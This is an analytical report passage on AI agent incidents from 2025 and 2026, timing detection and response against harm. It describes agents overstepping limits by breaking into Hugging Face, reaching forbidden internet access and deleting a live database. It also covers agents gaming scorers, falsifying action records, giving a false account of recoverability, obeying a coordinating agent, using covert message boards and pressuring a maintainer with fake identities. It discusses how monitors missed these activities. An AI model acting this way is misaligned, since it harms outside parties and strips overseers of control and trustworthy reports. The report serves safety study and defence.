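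Leveson's view also covers the people and organisations behind the equipment. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, similarly rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traces the causes to decisions, actions and failures to act. Replacing the gauge at Buncefield would still have left a depot where staff did not consistently log faults and managers did not know how often the equipment failed.

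The clock still applies when no part has failed, because the warning margin doesn't depend on the onset. The alarm can also respond to a dangerous condition of the whole system. In Spain, that might have been a shortage of equipment ready to absorb a rise in voltage, and the panel recommends making such reserves visible in real time. Organisational reform could prevent the next accident, but it doesn't give operators more time during the present one.

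This reply requires someone to identify the dangerous condition in advance, which is hardest for interactions that nobody has seen before. Listing faulty parts is easier than listing dangerous combinations, and neither list will be complete.

Monitoring each agent for goal drift is therefore not enough for a company with several agents. Suppose one agent cuts routine orders whenever spending is too high, and another pays for urgent deliveries whenever stock runs low. The cuts cause shortages, and the urgent deliveries then raise spending, which leads to more cuts. Both agents are still pursuing their assigned goals, so even a perfect drift monitor would not raise an alarm. An alarm on total spending could detect the loop without anyone having to decide which agent was at fault.

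## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 against the same clock

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI later published a table of events, most of them timed to the minute, so we can calculate the intervals between them much as we can for a power failure. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

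### Two months of signs

OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a request for it on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

The table shows the time from each sign to 04:38 on 11 July, when Hugging Face's servers first returned internal data to an agent. All times are in UTC.

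| Date and time | Sign | Time left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | First message on the board | 59 days 12 hours | None recorded |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and sees forbidden internet access | About 45 days | None recorded |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about probing of the internal network | About 2 weeks | Staff investigate, and the run continues |
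| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff open a security incident after the server fails | 5 days 9 hours | Staff take the server offline and rebuild it |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt system | 3 days 5 hours | None recorded |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find and share Hugging Face credentials | 19 hours | None recorded |

On 27 June, the responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it's likely in part because an alert about hacking looks fairly normal during a test that asks agents to hack.

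The response in July was much faster. Heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. But the incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier.

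OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of METR with help from Redwood Research, examines about 1,300 agent transcripts from the incident. The earliest of those runs began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents were on the internet three hours later.

Rebuilding the server had erased the messages and closed the known security holes, but it had not removed what the research model had learned in training. The model had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating in unauthorised ways.

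### The intrusion and the stop

Until 11 July, most agents on the board were working on other ways to cheat. That morning, one of them obtained data from Hugging Face, and others quickly joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, and that roughly 700 joined in all. At 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure of data, an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's servers.

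This growth affects estimates of H. The earlier formula for the average time to harm assumed a fixed number of drifted agents, but here the number involved grew severalfold within a day, so an estimate made in the morning would have been badly wrong by the afternoon.

OpenAI's responders did not end the intrusion. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended these runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

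The alert that finally led to a stop was about a different attack. By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at 12:03 a security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, which was 5 hours 34 minutes later. In the meantime, at 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. The margin for that harm was therefore

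2 h 40 min − 5 h 34 min = −2 h 54 min.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in.

Stopping the agents completely also took longer than 5 hours 34 minutes, which covers only the time until responders began. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported the research model's whole family shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

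### Two ways to time the same incident

The onset could be the first message in May or the return to the internet on 8 July. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes the attack as between five days and two months in the making. The alarm could also be either the one in June that identified the message board or the one on 19 July that led to a stop.

| | Onset 12 May, alarm 27 June | Onset 8 July, alarm 19 July |
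|---|---|---|
| D | About 46 days | 11 days 12 hours |
| R, until responders began stopping runs | About 22 days | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| H, until Hugging Face disclosed data | 59 days 12 hours | 3 days 5 hours |
| Margin | About −8 days 13 hours | About −8 days 13 hours |

The margin is the same in both versions because it depends only on when the harm and the stop occurred, but the two versions suggest different remedies. In the first, OpenAI had about two weeks to respond after the alarm and did not use them. No response could have helped in the second, because the alarm came more than a week too late.

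Leech and Fraser write that OpenAI repeatedly failed to monitor, detect and respond over the two months. The event table best supports the claim that OpenAI failed to respond, since its staff noticed part of the problem in May, June and early July. The claim that OpenAI failed to detect the problem fits the period from 8 to 19 July, when hundreds of agents used a new message board without triggering an alert.

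Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible belonged to runs that began in July. OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests switched off until it understood why the agents were communicating.

### Would today's monitor have prevented the breach?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is a prediction, because the monitor was not running on these evaluations, since OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly for internal coding work.

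The agents' reasoning makes it fairly believable. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI describes the models as highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer. The monitor would also have had many chances. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If the monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, it would have flagged at least one of them with probability

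$$1 - 0.95^{53} \approx 93\%.$$

The real figure could be lower, because copies of one model are not fully independent.

The reasoning text may also have been more trustworthy than the record of actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions, apparently as small tests, but the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI, however, says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless the transcripts came from different logs.

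OpenAI says it used hindsight to get better at finding this kind of behaviour in its retrospective reviews of old runs. It does not say whether the deployed monitor received the same improvements. If it did, good performance on this incident would be weak evidence of how the monitor would handle the next one.

OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the monitor. Its technical report describes reward hacking as common to all current frontier models, so a monitor that paged staff about every attempt to cheat would page them constantly. If it flagged 2% of 20,000 runs for ordinary cheating, the first alert about the message board would be one of about 400, and the security team might not read it for hours.

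No outsider has confirmed the claim either. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

OpenAI's wording, "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach, leaves open when the page would have come, and it might also have been too late for another victim. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents began running code in a system set up by a customer of the cloud company Modal. A page exactly 24 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come 20 hours after that, while a page sent with the first message on the rebuilt server, at 16:01 on 8 July, would have come 16 hours before it.

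Even a 24-hour warning would have left enough time to protect Hugging Face. If staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs with more than 18 hours left. But people would still have had to decide to stop the runs, and in June they let the run continue after identifying the right evaluation and finding the message board.

An alert from a reasoning monitor might have been more persuasive than the June alert, because it could have quoted an agent's plan to break into another company. But an earlier alert, while giving staff more time to respond, usually contains less alarming evidence. In the earliest activity, agents were asking each other for help with their tasks, which OpenAI's staff had already seen in May and June and had not stopped.

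OpenAI later adopted a rule that staff must pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have made more difference than the monitor alone. The June alert was true, so under the rule staff should have paused the run. OpenAI could test this by mixing early transcripts from the incident with ordinary ones, giving them to responders who don't know which are which, and counting how often they pause the right runs.

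### Had the agents' goals changed?

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were still trying to pass their assigned tasks, but by forbidden means. OpenAI calls their actions a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that believed their task was impossible looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead.

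This was also the main reason for attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and it classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents probably didn't need the attack even to cheat. They had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of setting up the board. They didn't rely on those flags because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't checking this.

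The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. If so, the board worsened existing misbehaviour but did not start it. One agent's reasoning fits this account well: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents do seem to have drifted, however. Members of the board ran experiments that could give the others useful information but were likely to ruin the task of the agent that volunteered. One agent that had promised to take part reasoned, "We should obey collective." Others urged a second agent to end its run for the group's benefit while it still had a very large budget for its own task, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that gives up its task to help strangers cheat on theirs has stopped pursuing its assigned goal.

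Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of succeeding at their own tasks, so they may have thought they were giving up little. But failing at a task doesn't explain why an agent would adopt someone else's. Leech and Fraser suggest that agents treated the board as an authority comparable to the developer's instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent, which was not a principal and had no right to set anyone's goal.

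Other agents on the board kept their own goals. The agent that first proposed a risky way to collect information about the scorer set it up in its own run, then removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it might have made the agent's own task fail. We can't say what share of the agents drifted. Of the 100 agents, 21 gave helping peers or the group as one of their reasons, but an agent can help others while still pursuing its own goal.

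OpenAI's account supports both interpretations. OpenAI calls the behaviour a byproduct of the task, but it also says that messages between agents caused models to "deviate from their goal". It reports that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common during one of the research model's training runs. To the extent that the agents learned to misbehave in training, before July, their runs contain no point at which drift began. It is likely that training had encouraged the agents to use forbidden means, and that some of them drifted after joining the board.

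### The UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

The institute's cybersecurity test, mentioned earlier, led to a similar incident a few weeks later, but the institute responded much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, which had open access to the internet. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

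In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a general security system flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. D was therefore between two and three and a half days, and R was at most about an hour. Even if D was only two days, detection took about 98% of the total time.

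The institute plans to introduce real-time monitoring. If a monitor had raised an alarm at the first unsanctioned action and staff had responded as quickly as they actually did, the episode would have lasted about an hour instead of days. The new system is meant to be able to block actions as they happen, which could matter more than a faster alarm because nobody can recall a deceptive message after a real person has read it. The institute is also tightening control over internet access, which would limit the damage from anything the monitor misses.

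AISI, like Anthropic, thinks the agents were still trying to complete their assigned task, which makes this a case of forbidden means. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty prompts are only part of the explanation. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

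### A wiki, a police tip and a deleted database

OODA Loop's *OpenAI agent swarm exposes a blind spot in AI containment* reports another case involving OpenAI's agents. For six weeks in the summer of 2026, the agents used an old German wiki for software developers as a private message board without OpenAI's knowledge. Independent researchers discovered the activity and found that the agents had traded answers to timed tasks. This also looks like a case of forbidden means, because trading answers is cheating on an assigned task. Anyone could have read the wiki, which suggests that evidence can be public for weeks without anyone at the responsible company looking at it.

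Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in July and October 2026. In one case disclosed in October, a Claude model had submitted a false tip in July to a police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The false report was complete once the model submitted it, so H was a single action and only a check before submission could have prevented it. A monitor that found it the same day could still have let Anthropic warn the police before anyone spent time on it.

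Most of the October cases, like the URL-shortening ones described earlier, fit the category of forbidden means, but that doesn't explain why a model would invent a tip about a murder. The model may have been filling in a form as part of a task without recognising that the website was real, or it may have lost track of the task altogether.

The best-known incident of 2025 occurred in July, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

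Lemkin found out about the deletion only after it happened, and a monitor that read completed actions would also have detected it too late. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which would stop the same command from reaching a customer's real data. The agent still seemed to be working on the application, so it had probably broken a limit or made a serious mistake rather than drifted from its goal. Its later explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible but false account of its behaviour.

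### What the difference means for a monitor

A monitor that checked only whether an agent was still working on its assigned task would have passed most of the agents in these incidents. To catch an agent using forbidden means, it must also check the task's limits, such as which systems the agent may use and which people it may contact. Limits are often easier to check than goals. For example, a monitor can detect that an agent is connected to Hugging Face when its task does not allow this, without inferring the agent's goal.

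A monitor that only checks whether an agent stays within its limits can miss goal drift. An agent might ruin its own task to help others while staying entirely inside its own test environment, where it has permission to act. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare the agent's behaviour with its goal. A company therefore needs both checks, but in these incidents most of the harm to outsiders came from agents that crossed a limit.

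The use of forbidden means is also easier to time, because the clock can start at the first action outside the limits. OpenAI could date the agents' return to the internet to 00:06 on 8 July. By contrast, an agent that gradually came to put the group's interests before its own task might have had no clear moment of change.

It also matters whether the monitor reads one agent's record or many. A single agent's log might show only some odd requests to a package server. The server held more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, and a monitor watching it would have had much stronger evidence. The agents' combined load on the server was the sign that finally forced OpenAI to act in early July.

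Companies can't count on other agents to raise the alarm. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered warning a person about what was happening. They found between three and six, and none of them gave the warning.

The difference also affects how to respond, because a restart may correct drift but not habits learned in training. The tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July are an example.

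### The incidents compared

Only the first two rows have enough information to calculate a margin, and it is negative in both. In the first row, the clock starts on 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet.

| Incident | D | R | H | Drift or forbidden means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 days 12 hours | At least 5 hours 34 minutes | 3 days 5 hours | Mostly means, with some drift |
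| OpenAI agents, OpenAI's own systems | Unknown | At least 5 hours 34 minutes | D plus 2 hours 40 minutes | Probably means |
| AISI test | 2 to 3½ days | About 1 hour at most | Unknown (no lasting harm found) | Means |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki | About six weeks or more | Unknown | Unknown | Means |
| Claude, false police tip | Up to about two months | Unknown | One action | Unknown |
| Replit agent, deleted database | Unknown (noticed after the deletion) | Unknown | Probably one command, though the data was recoverable | Means or a mistake |
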